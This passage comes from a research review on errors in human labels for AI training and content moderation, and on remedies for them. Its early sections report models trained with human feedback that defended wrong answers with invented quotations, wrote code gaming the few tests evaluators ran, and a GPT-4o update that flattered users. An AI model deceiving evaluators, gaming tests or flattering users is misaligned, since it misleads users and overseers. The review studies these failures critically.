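| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
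| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the reading task, the trained models backed up wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators tried. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models misled people far less often.

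The experiment became well known, but its training set-up had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models in the reading task were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument that sounded good but could not check whether it was true. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the critics ran the original set-up themselves, the model learned to pick the same option, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

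Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy barely rose above guessing, so access to the whole passage made a large difference.

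The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. The critics answered that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper never mentioned the restriction.

This failed replication covered one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study. The corrected model still gave wrong answers 28% of the time, and nobody tested whether people found those answers more convincing than before. In the programming task, the software also cut off about a third of the problems, but the critics did not retrain that model.

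The original results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. They are better evidence about the narrower case where feedback cannot depend on whether an answer is true. Some paid raters may be close to this case, such as the one who had five minutes to check videos that could last three hours. But this is an analogy, because the experiment did not use labels from raters under such limits.

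### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can encourage a model to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products that learn from their users. The clearest public case of user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

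The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

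OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. Its automated tests did not measure sycophancy specifically, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. The user trial could not easily expose the sycophancy because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward.

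The case shows that a bias in human feedback can plausibly reach a widely used product, and that tests based on similar feedback can miss it. It is weak evidence about paid raters, because the feedback that OpenAI blamed came from users, who were reacting to answers about their own lives and opinions, had no instructions, and chose when to give feedback. OpenAI did not explain what its main reward signal consisted of. If it included paid raters' labels, those labels may even have helped to restrain the flattery.

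Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that people who rate answers to their own prompts prefer sycophantic answers more often than independent raters do, because an answer that agrees with the prompt also agrees with the person judging it. A developer could test this by giving the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent raters, then comparing how often each group preferred the answer that agreed with the prompt.

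### Why RLHF works despite noisy labels

The objection that RLHF works well in practice is largely right when errors are random. Even with a fifth of labels flipped, the better answer in a pair is still preferred more often, and Gao and colleagues found some benefit from training with 45% of labels wrong. A developer whose raters make occasional random mistakes has little reason to worry if it has plenty of data and the judgments are not too subtle.

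The objection is much weaker for errors that raters share. The experiments showing that training tolerates noisy labels mostly left such errors out, and similar people can make the same errors in a final evaluation, as probably happened in the trial of the GPT-4o update.

Training can also succeed on average but fail on particular kinds of question. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, stronger optimisation made answers more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on the rest. A developer who looked only at the average could see an improvement and miss the questions where training had made answers worse.

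A good chatbot doesn't necessarily mean the labels were good, either. OpenAI trains on several reward signals, and other developers combine human preferences with checkable tasks and AI feedback. Some of these other signals may correct biases in the human labels, as OpenAI believes its main signal did until the update weakened it. To measure the harm from the labels alone, a developer would have to correct a sample of them, retrain the model with everything else unchanged and compare the results, as Zhu and Kang did with their database queries.

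## Trials of methods for more reliable human labels

Zhu and Kang got better models by correcting wrong labels one at a time, but a developer can hardly do that for hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Less laborious methods are meant to prevent mistakes, find them afterwards or limit the harm they do in training. Researchers have tested several of these, though often on tasks very different from moderation and chatbots, such as outlining surgical instruments in video frames.

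The trials also measure success in different ways. Some show only that raters agree more after the change. Others compare the labels with trusted answers, which is better evidence because raters can agree on a mistake. Very few check whether a model trained on the new labels is better, which is what an AI developer ultimately wants to know.

### Estimating each rater's error rates

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) described a way to estimate how often each person makes each kind of mistake, even when nobody knows the correct answers. They intended it for medical records, but it suits any task in which several people sort the same items into categories.

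Suppose reviewers A, B and C each decide whether to flag the same 1,000 posts:

| Who flagged the post | Posts |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 74 |
| A and B, but not C | 43 |
| C and one of the others | 22 |
| Only A | 142 |
| Only B | 142 |
| Only C | 12 |
| Nobody | 565 |

The method starts from the majority's decisions and corrects them in repeated rounds:

1. Treat the majority's decision on each post as correct for now. At least two reviewers flagged 139 posts, so these count as violations and the other 861 as harmless.
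2. Work out each reviewer's error rates against those answers. A and B each flagged 92% of the violations but also 16.5% of the harmless posts. C flagged 69% of the violations and only 1.4% of the harmless posts.
3. Use these rates to reconsider each post. Take the 43 posts that A and B flagged and C did not. The chance that a post is a violation and gets these three decisions is 0.139 × 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.31, or 0.036. The chance that it is harmless and gets them is 0.861 × 0.165 × 0.165 × 0.986, or 0.023. The probability that it is a violation is therefore 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.023), or 61%.
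4. Recalculate the error rates, counting each of those posts as 61% of a violation, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The figure for the 43 posts falls to 49% in the next round and eventually settles at about 18%. By then, the method estimates that A and B flag about 20% of harmless posts and C only 2%. A majority vote would remove all 43 posts, while this method would keep them.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a similar case in which two of three raters choose a label with an estimated probability of only 11%. They point out that a rater with a strong, consistent bias can still provide useful information, because the method accounts for the bias. A rater who picks labels without regard to the item has no effect on the result.

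The calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If A and B both flag satire because they misread the same rule, the calculation treats their agreement as evidence that satire breaks the rules, and it may rate C as less reliable for correctly disagreeing. Shared errors are as much of a problem here as they are for averaging.

### Gains over a majority vote

On real data, more complex methods of combining labels often do only slightly better than majority voting. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) compared methods on 19 datasets, covering tasks such as identifying dog breeds and judging whether websites were suitable for children. The Dawid-Skene method averaged 83.1% accuracy and majority voting 82.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the datasets had about five or more labels per item, mostly from reliable workers, and majority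 voting does well in those conditions.

Estimating each rater's error rate should help more when there are only a few labels per item or some raters are unreliable. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that Dawid-Skene, which estimates these rates, was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting when some annotators were adversarial, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more accurate when none were. The gain rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed members of a category more often than they wrongly included other items. A simpler method, which weighted annotators by how well they matched the consensus, was no better than majority voting when each item had three labels. The consensus was wrong on a fifth of the items, which made it a poor measure of annotators' accuracy.

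Dawid-Skene can also do worse than a vote. In one example from *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), the method finds a few experts among many people who answer at random. In another, people are expert in only one type of item, and the method can give most of the weight to one group of specialists and then mislabel the items they know little about. This could happen in a moderation team where some people are good at recognising scams and others know the local slurs.

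Facebook adapted the approach for moderation. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that estimates how common violations are, how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake, and how likely each decision is to be right. The system can also treat a classifier's score as another reviewer's opinion. Facebook obtains an extra review only when confidence in a decision is too low.

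Facebook (2020) reported that CLARA needed up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting, but this does not mean its decisions were more accurate. The company also published a graph of accuracy against the number of reviews, but the mistakes and correct answers were simulated, so the graph does not show how much real decisions improved. Facebook acknowledged that reviewers often make mistakes on the same difficult items, which conflicts with the assumption that their mistakes are independent.

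Nguyen and colleagues also found that CLARA's estimates of the prevalence of violations remained reliable when review quality changed. That should help with problems like the apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025, which Meta attributed to changes in reviewer training and workflow. If Meta was still using CLARA then, it did not prevent that apparent rise.

AI developers could use the same method for safety labels if the policy settles most cases. It is less suitable for preference labels because it assumes that every item has one correct label. If 60 raters always prefer full lock-picking instructions and 40 always prefer advice to call a locksmith, the method would probably rate the 40 as inaccurate, although they only have a different preference.

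### Hidden test items

Another way to find unreliable raters is to mix in test items whose answers the buyer already knows. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test items should be about the square root of the number of labels a rater provides, or 20 for 400 labels. It also warns that test items from a small pool come up repeatedly and raters start to flag them.

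*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) found signs that some workers rating video quality were exploiting the original test items, possibly by using information stored in the video files. The researchers made new items without this weakness and rejected 38.8% of submissions based on them. The remaining participants passed a separate set of hidden tests 97.5% of the time.

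The new test items also changed the final ratings. With the original items, people rated lightly compressed videos 1.9 points worse on average. With the new ones, the difference was only 0.1 points, close to what was expected, since nobody should be able to see such light compression. The original items had let through enough bad data to reverse the conclusion, so better items made the ratings more accurate in this case.

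Test items are harder to write for preference labels, because people can reasonably prefer different answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that the items should look like ordinary ones and have answers that nearly everyone agrees on. High agreement makes careless raters easier to detect. If careless raters guess, they choose answer A 50% of the time, so a handful of pairs on which 95% of attentive raters choose A will expose most of them. If only 55% of attentive raters chose A, a developer would need more than 100 times as many pairs to tell the two groups apart.

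Liu and colleagues tested such items on the recruitment site Prolific. The items revealed raters' behaviour better than a standard survey check, which tells people to pick a particular answer to prove they are reading. This is evidence that test items can detect poor work on AI preference labels, but not that they improve a reward model.

The researchers also analysed a contract that pays raters a bonus if they pass a test. In their mathematical model, checking more items helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because raters adjust their effort to the test. Quadrupling the number of test items cuts the loss from imperfect monitoring by only slightly more than half.

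The test items were chosen with the help of a reward model. If that model gives higher scores to long answers, the "correct" answers may tend to be the longer ones, and raters who resist that bias could lose the bonus. Items that everyone finds easy are also a poor measure of how well a rater judges difficult ones.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used such checks to collect a large preference dataset. In the training phase, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, and raters later had to explain 28% of their choices in writing. The researchers removed more than 350 raters who had repeatedly failed checks, some of them for copying explanations or apparently writing them with AI. They did not compare the result with a dataset collected without the checks, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

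### Clearer instructions and worked examples

Test items can catch annotators who ignore the instructions, but better instructions may prevent mistakes by those trying to follow them. In the largest relevant trial, a medical imaging study called *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), 924 annotators outlined surgical instruments and produced 57,648 annotated images. The study used three sets of instructions: 168 words of basic text, 446 words with good and bad examples, and 961 words with pictures, including rare cases.

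Four annotation companies also had quality-assurance staff check each image and correct the annotations where they thought necessary. Even when these staff had detailed instructions, their checks did not change the median quality score at two companies and improved it by less than 2% at the others. Most of the severe errors remained. Giving annotators better instructions had a much larger effect.

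The trial measured accuracy, since the researchers had reference outlines for the instruments. Each company received the shortest instructions first and the longest last, so some other change over time could have contributed to the results, although different annotators did each round. A second person's check might also be more useful in moderation, where a reviewer can overlook one sentence. But the trial is a good reason not to assume that adding a layer of supervisors will fix labels that come from poor instructions.

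More detail is riskier when the category itself is a matter of judgment. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a UCLA research project that classified television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting coders to agree, and succeeded. But the coding put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

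Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, small pilot studies and short tasks, but warn against trying to define a vague concept exhaustively. Like the list of banned slurs, a safety rule against "violent content" that covered every fall and punch would be easy to apply consistently but would probably block a lot of slapstick.

Worked examples are a common compromise between a vague principle and a long list of rules. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) reports a small trial of them with seven computer science students. The students read the reasoning that an AI model had written in response to harmful requests, then predicted whether its final answer would be safe. Those who first received 100 correctly labeled examples did worse on the 60 test items than those who received none.

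In interviews, the students seemed to have picked up irrelevant patterns, such as the length of the reasoning and its use of transition phrases. One said that studying the examples properly would have taken 20 hours. Seven people are too few to establish that examples do harm in general. The task was also unusually difficult, because the model's written reasoning was often a poor guide to what it would do. Examples might work better if they explained, as legal precedents do, which feature decided each case, but this experiment did not test that.

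Practice alone can also make raters more confident without showing that they are more accurate. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled attempts at social influence became faster, felt more competent and noticed more of the possible consequences for the target. But the task is highly subjective, and even with practice people agreed only moderately with each other and with their own earlier labels.

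### Discussion between raters

Discussion can reveal that two people have read an instruction differently. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) describes a meeting with graduate students who were dividing contributions to French public consultations into separate arguments. A score for how much their divisions differed, where 0 means no difference, fell from 0.10 before the meeting to 0.08 afterwards.

The paper describes this as an improvement in quality, but it measures only agreement. There were five annotators, and one missed the meeting and received a written report instead. No comparison group continued without a meeting, so some of the increase in agreement could be due to practice. Discussion also has limits when people hold different views, as with the three psychiatrists who trained together and still gave very different scores.

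People may also change their labels to fit in with a confident or senior colleague. To detect this, a developer could have raters record their labels before and after the discussion, then compare both sets with specialists' answers. If the raters agreed more but were no more accurate, the discussion would have produced only conformity. For preference labels without a settled answer, the developer could at least keep the original choices.

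Discussing every item would take a lot of time. Koshy and colleagues designed Venire, a system for Reddit moderators that predicts which comments they would disagree about and sends those to a panel. If a community has 1,000 comments to review, having three people judge each one takes 3,000 decisions. Using three-person panels for only the 100 comments most likely to cause disagreement, and one moderator for each of the rest, takes 1,200. The method depends on choosing the right comments, because a panel never sees mistakes on comments where the software predicts agreement.

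### Pointing reviewers to likely violations

The best trial on actual moderation tested a tool that helps reviewers find violations but leaves the decision to them. In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) describe how reviewers at Google had to check long videos against hundreds of detailed policies. Reviewers could not watch everything, so two people might miss different violations because they had watched different parts.

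The researchers trained a model to estimate where in a video violations were likely. The first version of the tool showed these estimates for seven policies as graphs below the video. The second version covered 18 policies and marked segments, which reviewers could accept or reject. Two ordinary reviewers and one expert reviewed each video, and the researchers treated the expert's decision as correct.

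| Comparison on ordinary videos | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs, compared with no hints | +9.8% | +1.4% |
| Graphs and marked segments, compared with graphs alone | +10.0% | +5.6% |

Google published only relative changes, not the underlying scores, so a 10% gain could mean a rise in precision from 60% to 66%. On a set of videos that all had hints, adding the marked segments raised recall by 14% and reduced disagreement by 32%.

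Deodhar and colleagues found little sign that reviewers accepted whatever the tool suggested or stopped looking elsewhere. Reviewers accepted only 35% of the suggested segments, and 56% of the violations they marked did not overlap with a suggestion. But the paper describes the experts as "looking beyond ML-hints", which suggests that they could see the hints too. If so, the hints may have led experts and ordinary reviewers to make the same mistakes, making the tool look better than it was.

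This is also one of the few trials that tested models trained on the labels. Within three months of the first version's introduction, the models that generated the hints improved by 5% to 9% in three policy areas, on a measure combining precision and recall. The researchers tested them on labels that people had made without marked segments. However, the models also had about 12% more examples of violations to train on, so the improvement may have come from having more labels rather than better ones.

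A similar tool could help raters check long AI conversations for harmful passages. It would be harder to use for preference labels, since a hint about which answer is better would largely determine the rater's choice.

### Experts, pay and time

Google's experts had a record of making better decisions than ordinary reviewers. They also had no fixed productivity targets and could spend longer on each video, so their example does not show how much expertise helps apart from the extra time.

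Better raters seem to be most useful on difficult items. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), a study of search-engine labelling, found that the best workers were significantly better than the weakest on harder tasks but differed very little from them on easy ones. In the study of social influence, experts also agreed more with each other and with their own earlier labels than non-experts did, though agreement does not prove accuracy. A developer with a limited budget would therefore probably do better to send experts only the hard cases than to have them label everything.

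In the study of surgical images, the more expensive labels were worse. Rädsch and colleagues paid more per image on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can take on small tasks, than any of the annotation companies charged. About 20% of the annotated images from Mechanical Turk were spam, while the companies produced none, and the companies' share of images without severe errors was more than twice as high. The companies and Mechanical Turk also differ in how they recruit, train and supervise workers, so this comparison does not show that higher pay is ineffective.

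None of these trials changed only the pay or only the time limit. Workers' accounts give good reason to think tight limits and pay per task encourage shortcuts, but the size of the effect is unknown. A developer could measure the effect of time limits by randomly giving the same raters either two or six minutes for comparable items, at the same hourly rate, and scoring both sets against specialists' answers. It could test pay separately by varying how raters are paid while keeping the time limit fixed. If longer limits helped only with difficult items, the developer could extend the limit for just those items, which might not cost very much.

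### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers can also drop raters whose labels seem unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that doing so changed some majority labels in the harm ratings, but the dataset has no answer key to show whether the new labels are more accurate. The researchers say the effect of such filtering on reward models remains an open question.

The filter also raises the dataset's average harm rating, because raters with higher inconsistency scores tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). It may remove some careful raters who gave different scores to dangerous and harmless requests on the same theme.

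Filtering by agreement with other people is riskier still. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer direct answers to questions about locks, and 20 prefer cautious ones. Everyone repeats their own choice 95% of the time:

| | Raters kept | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | 100 | About 65% |
| **Remove raters who often contradict themselves** | 100 | About 65% |
| **Remove raters who often disagree with the majority** | 80 | About 90% |

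The last filter produces the cleanest-looking data because it removes all 20 raters with the minority view, even though they were as consistent as the rest. Filtering raters by their consistency on repeated items avoids this problem, provided the developer repeats the same items rather than using different requests on one theme. Even then, the filter would discard labels on a subject from people who are unsure about it.

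### Keeping disagreement in the model

A developer can keep the minority's labels and train a model to predict how opinions divide. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, a model trained on all the labels can learn that about 60% of people prefer A, while one trained on the majority label learns only that A is better. A more ambitious version also records who gave each label and predicts the choices of particular groups or individuals. The developer could then have the chatbot ask what the user wants, or choose an answer that few people strongly dislike.

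Kraus and Kroll argue that how to treat disagreement between labelers depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is a mistake. But when people judge whether a remark is sexist, they rely on their own experience and beliefs, so their disagreement is worth keeping. Many tasks fall in between. Even for subjective tasks, they advise looking first for confusing instructions and careless errors, because some disagreement is always noise.

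*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a technique that can give a set of plausible labels instead of a single one, to study annotator disagreement. It draws on four datasets in which people rated content on a scale, including 627 tweets rated for hate speech and 2,094 YouTube comments rated for how unacceptable they were. One of its measures is how often each annotator departs from the majority.

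These studies do not establish that keeping disagreement in AI training makes a chatbot better. The case for it is still mainly an argument about what labels mean. A sensible test would be whether the model can predict how a new group of raters will divide. If it predicts that 40% will object to an answer, about 40% should object. Scoring the model against majority labels would not test this, since a model that ignored raters in the minority could still get a perfect score.

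### Training that allows for wrong labels

The remaining option is to accept that some labels are wrong and adjust the training. If a developer knows that raters flip a share *e* of labels at random, it can reverse the effect:

true preference = (observed preference − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

If 20% of labels are flipped, correcting an observed preference of 74% gives (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 90%, which is the raters' true preference in the earlier example. Including this correction in a reward model's training formula can recover the larger gap in scores.

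The correction is sensitive to the assumed error rate. If the true preference is 90% and raters flip 10% of labels, the developer will observe 82%. If the developer then corrects for a 20% flip rate, the result is 103%, which is impossible, and training would keep pushing the scores further apart. Shared bias is a worse problem. If raters choose longer answers 60% of the time only because they look thorough, the same correction raises that to 67%, because it treats the bias as a real preference weakened by random mistakes.

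Another approach gives some comparisons more influence than others. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies this to reward models, whose training data often combine several sources of varying quality. The usual formula penalises the model more the lower it scores the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A weighted version multiplies each comparison's penalty by its estimated value for training, so a comparison with a weight of 0 has no effect.

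The paper reports that weighting works on real human preferences in a variety of settings, which makes it more relevant to AI labels than most of the other trials. But the weights have to be based on some idea of good performance. If a developer chooses them to match trusted labels that favour confident wording, the weights will favour it too.

### Comparing the remedies

A developer choosing between these remedies needs to know what is causing its labeling errors, because a method that reduces errors from careless raters may do nothing about errors from a bad instruction. The evidence ratings below refer to accuracy unless otherwise noted.

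| Remedy | Type of error addressed | Strength of evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dawid-Skene and CLARA** | Individual raters' mistakes and steady biases | Moderate, mostly from other tasks; in moderation, CLARA reduced the number of reviews | Treating shared errors as correct and minority preferences as mistakes |
| **Hidden test items** | Guessing, inattention and cheating | Moderate for video ratings; for AI preference labels, they detected poor work | Workers recognise the items, or the items contain the developer's own bias |
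| **Clearer instructions** | Misreadings, including shared ones | Good for surgical images; in moderation, mainly evidence of higher agreement | Rigid rules that produce agreement on the wrong answer |
| **Labelled examples** | Misunderstanding of the task | Weak; they did not help in one small AI safety trial | Raters copy irrelevant patterns |
| **Discussion** | Different readings of the instructions | Weak; higher agreement in one small group outside moderation and AI | Conformity |
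| **Hints about likely violations** | Violations that reviewers overlook | Good for video moderation; untested here on AI labels | Reviewers rely on the hints too much |
| **Expert raters** | Mistakes on difficult items | Moderate, mostly from other tasks | High cost, and experts who disagree |
| **Removing inconsistent raters** | Careless or unstable labels | Weak; it changes AI safety labels, but its effect on reward models is untested | Loss of careful raters and minority views |
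| **Keeping disagreement** | Loss of minority views in a majority label | Weak for trained chatbots | Preserving noise as if it were opinion |
| **Noise-tolerant training** | Random errors and low-quality data | Promising for reward models trained on human preferences | Strengthening a bias that raters share |
| **Higher pay or more time** | Hurried mistakes and shortcuts | Plausible, but these trials did not test either separately | Paying more without fixing bad instructions |

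## Trials of exposure reduction and labelling by AI

Better instructions and test items may improve labels, but reviewers still see the same disturbing material. Employers can try to soften that material or help reviewers cope with it. They can also have an AI model do the labelling, which reduces people's exposure but changes where the mistakes come from.

### Blurred and greyscale images

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) compared six ways of showing images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person sorted nine images into categories such as sexual, graphic and safe, then answered a survey. The sorting and survey together took about 14 minutes. Some workers saw ordinary images and some saw a blur they could not change. The rest started with a strong blur and could reduce it with a slider, or reveal part of the image by clicking on it or hovering over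 it.

| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Said the work would leave them emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

Only the fixed blurs reduced accuracy significantly, and none of the designs significantly changed how long people took. Das and colleagues recommend the hover design, which also had significantly lower exhaustion scores than ordinary images. But those scores came from people imagining how a job would feel after seeing nine images, a third of them harmless. Judging by the percentages, each group probably had only about 30 to 40 people. Negative mood after the task hardly differed between designs.

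Google tested greyscale and blurred images on its own moderators in live review queues (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*). Moderators spent two weeks with ordinary images, then two weeks with either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people). Greyscale improved positive mood, blurring worsened it, and neither changed negative mood, according to a summary in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026). Das and colleagues add that moderators using greyscale still flagged the most violent images effectively. Because everyone saw the ordinary images first, some of the improvement may have come from expecting the new format to help.

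Lewitzka and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 309 online workers to see unaltered, greyscale or mildly blurred images. Each person judged 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, against rules based on Facebook's. They then read unrelated articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. Mood, anxiety and unwanted memories were about the same in all three groups.

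In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Most (70%) chose ordinary images, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. People who chose greyscale or blur had as much anxiety and as many unwanted memories afterwards as those who chose ordinary images, and found the memories slightly more distressing. Sensitive people may have been more likely to choose a modified format, so this does not show that the format caused the extra distress. Most of those who chose greyscale still believed it had softened the images. An employer who only asked moderators whether the tool helped would get a misleading answer.

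Accuracy was almost the same in every group, between 13.4 and 13.7 correct out of 14 clear violations. This is weak evidence that blurring doesn't reduce accuracy, because the researchers had chosen images that people could still recognise when blurred. They also excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong, which would have removed any people who missed many violations because of the blurring.

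These experiments give little reason to expect a fixed blur or greyscale to protect moderators. Letting people adjust each image is more promising, but Lewitzka and colleagues did not test this, since they offered only one choice for the whole session. Other filters may also work better. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring only part of an image reduced viewers' negative feelings by about 26% on average, and 103 of 107 people could still interpret it, mostly from the parts left clear. For video, *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports that a cartoon-style filter significantly reduced negative emotions. None of these trials followed moderators for longer than a few weeks or measured whether they became ill.

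### Softened text and pleasant breaks

Softening text is harder, because the wording is often what makes a post hateful. The system in *HateBuffer* hid the name of the targeted group and rewrote offensive phrases in milder language. In one version, people could click to see the original. As described earlier, the system did not improve users' emotions or reduce their fatigue. In interviews, however, they described it as a buffer that gave them time to prepare, so here too their impressions were better than their scores. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in all four groups, including the one that saw the original comments.

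Raters who label text for AI safety could use a similar tool if they could check the original. It would make less sense for preference labels, because if software rewrites both answers before the rater compares them, the label describes the rewritten versions.

Another approach is to leave the material unchanged and make breaks more pleasant. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had 387 people with moderation experience judge 200 invented posts in a session of about 45 minutes. After every 20 posts they had a 30-second break, during which some saw pictures of baby animals, some saw pictures of impressive landscapes and the rest saw no pictures. The pictures did little to help. People who had moderated for longer reacted worse, and Cook and colleagues suspect this cancelled out most of the benefit.

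Everyone in the experiment had the same breaks, so it tested the pictures and not the breaks. Positive material may also need to be more absorbing than a picture. In the study of video moderation, showing people pleasant videos between clips was the other technique that significantly reduced negative emotions.

The evidence on shorter exposure has a similar gap, because none of these trials varied how many hours a day people spent on disturbing material. A limit could plausibly help, since the surveys found more distress among moderators with daily exposure, but this evidence doesn't show whether two hours is much safer than four.

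### Resilience training and workplace support

The outsourcing company TaskUs gives its moderators paid time during shifts for training in skills such as calming the nervous system. In a longer study, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 of these moderators with surveys over 18 months. The researchers report that secondary trauma did not rise significantly and burnout rose slightly, and suggest that the training had a protective effect.

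The study cannot establish this, because it had no comparison group and every author worked for TaskUs. The company also screens applicants for psychological traits, so its moderators may cope better than others for reasons unrelated to the training.

Only 131 of the 311 had a third survey, and their scores differ from those of the whole group:

| Secondary trauma score (10 to 50) | First survey | Third survey |
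|---|---|---|
| Everyone available | 21.1 (311 people) | 21.2 (131 people) |
| The same 131 people | 20.2 | 21.2 |

The first row looks flat partly because it compares different people. The 180 people without a third survey must have started at about 21.8 on average, which means they began with more symptoms than the 131 who had one. They may have left the company, joined too late or chosen not to respond, but the researchers could not tell which. Among the 131, the score rose by a point, which was not statistically significant. Their burnout score also rose by about a point, which was significant but small.

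Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to deny some moderators support to create a control group. They suggest instead comparing different programmes, or different amounts of the same one. Such a trial could also record accuracy and speed, which this study did not measure.

Companies' descriptions of their support are much weaker evidence. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* mentions counselling and wellbeing options in its moderation software but gives no results. Counselling is of little use to moderators who cannot leave a queue to attend it. In 2019 Facebook introduced controls that let moderators blur images or mute sound, but Lewitzka and colleagues cite a survey in which access to such tools varied between moderators.

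None of these trials tested a labour standard or a union agreement, and there seems to be little or no published research on whether such measures improve reviewers' health or the quality of their labels. A company could test this by introducing the same limits on exposure and on targets at some sites several months before others, and using hidden test posts at every site to check the labels.

### How a model makes a label

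For a safety label, the developer gives a model the written policy and one item, and asks whether the item breaks the policy. For a preference label, the developer gives the model the user's question, two answers and a principle, such as "choose the more helpful answer unless it would assist a crime", and the model picks one answer. With a rubric, the model scores each answer on several listed points and the developer adds up the scores.

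The developer can also use the model's probabilities as labels. Suppose the model gives Answer A about picking the lock a 70% chance of being the better answer when A comes first, but 50% when A comes second. The order should not matter, so the developer might average the two and record a 60% preference for A. The developer can then train on these labels as it would on human ones.

Anthropic introduced an influential version of this method, called constitutional AI, in 2022. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit a list of written principles. It then chose which of two answers better followed a principle. Anthropic used those choices to train the reward model to prefer harmless answers. People still supplied the preference labels on helpfulness. DeepSeek's 2026 method also keeps some human annotations.

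Recent comparisons suggest that people and models agree well on clear cases and less well on difficult ones, such as the borderline responses in the *BabelSafe* benchmark. These comparisons do not show whether the people or the models are right when they disagree.

The Reddit study by Alipour and colleagues uses a harder test because it compares models with decisions moderators made in practice. On disputed comments in typical communities, the best model matched a given moderator's decision roughly 46% to 60% of the time. It did better when the comment contained clear clues, when the moderator was more experienced, and when the moderator had removed the comment instead of approving it. The models had the community's description and rules but not the rest of the conversation, which a moderator could read, so some of their mistakes may reflect missing context more than poor judgment. The models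 tested, such as GPT-5 Mini, are also weaker than current ones.

### Meta's move to AI review

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was bringing more advanced AI into its moderation. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. In early tests, the systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta says it puts AI in charge only where the AI has consistently done better than existing methods.

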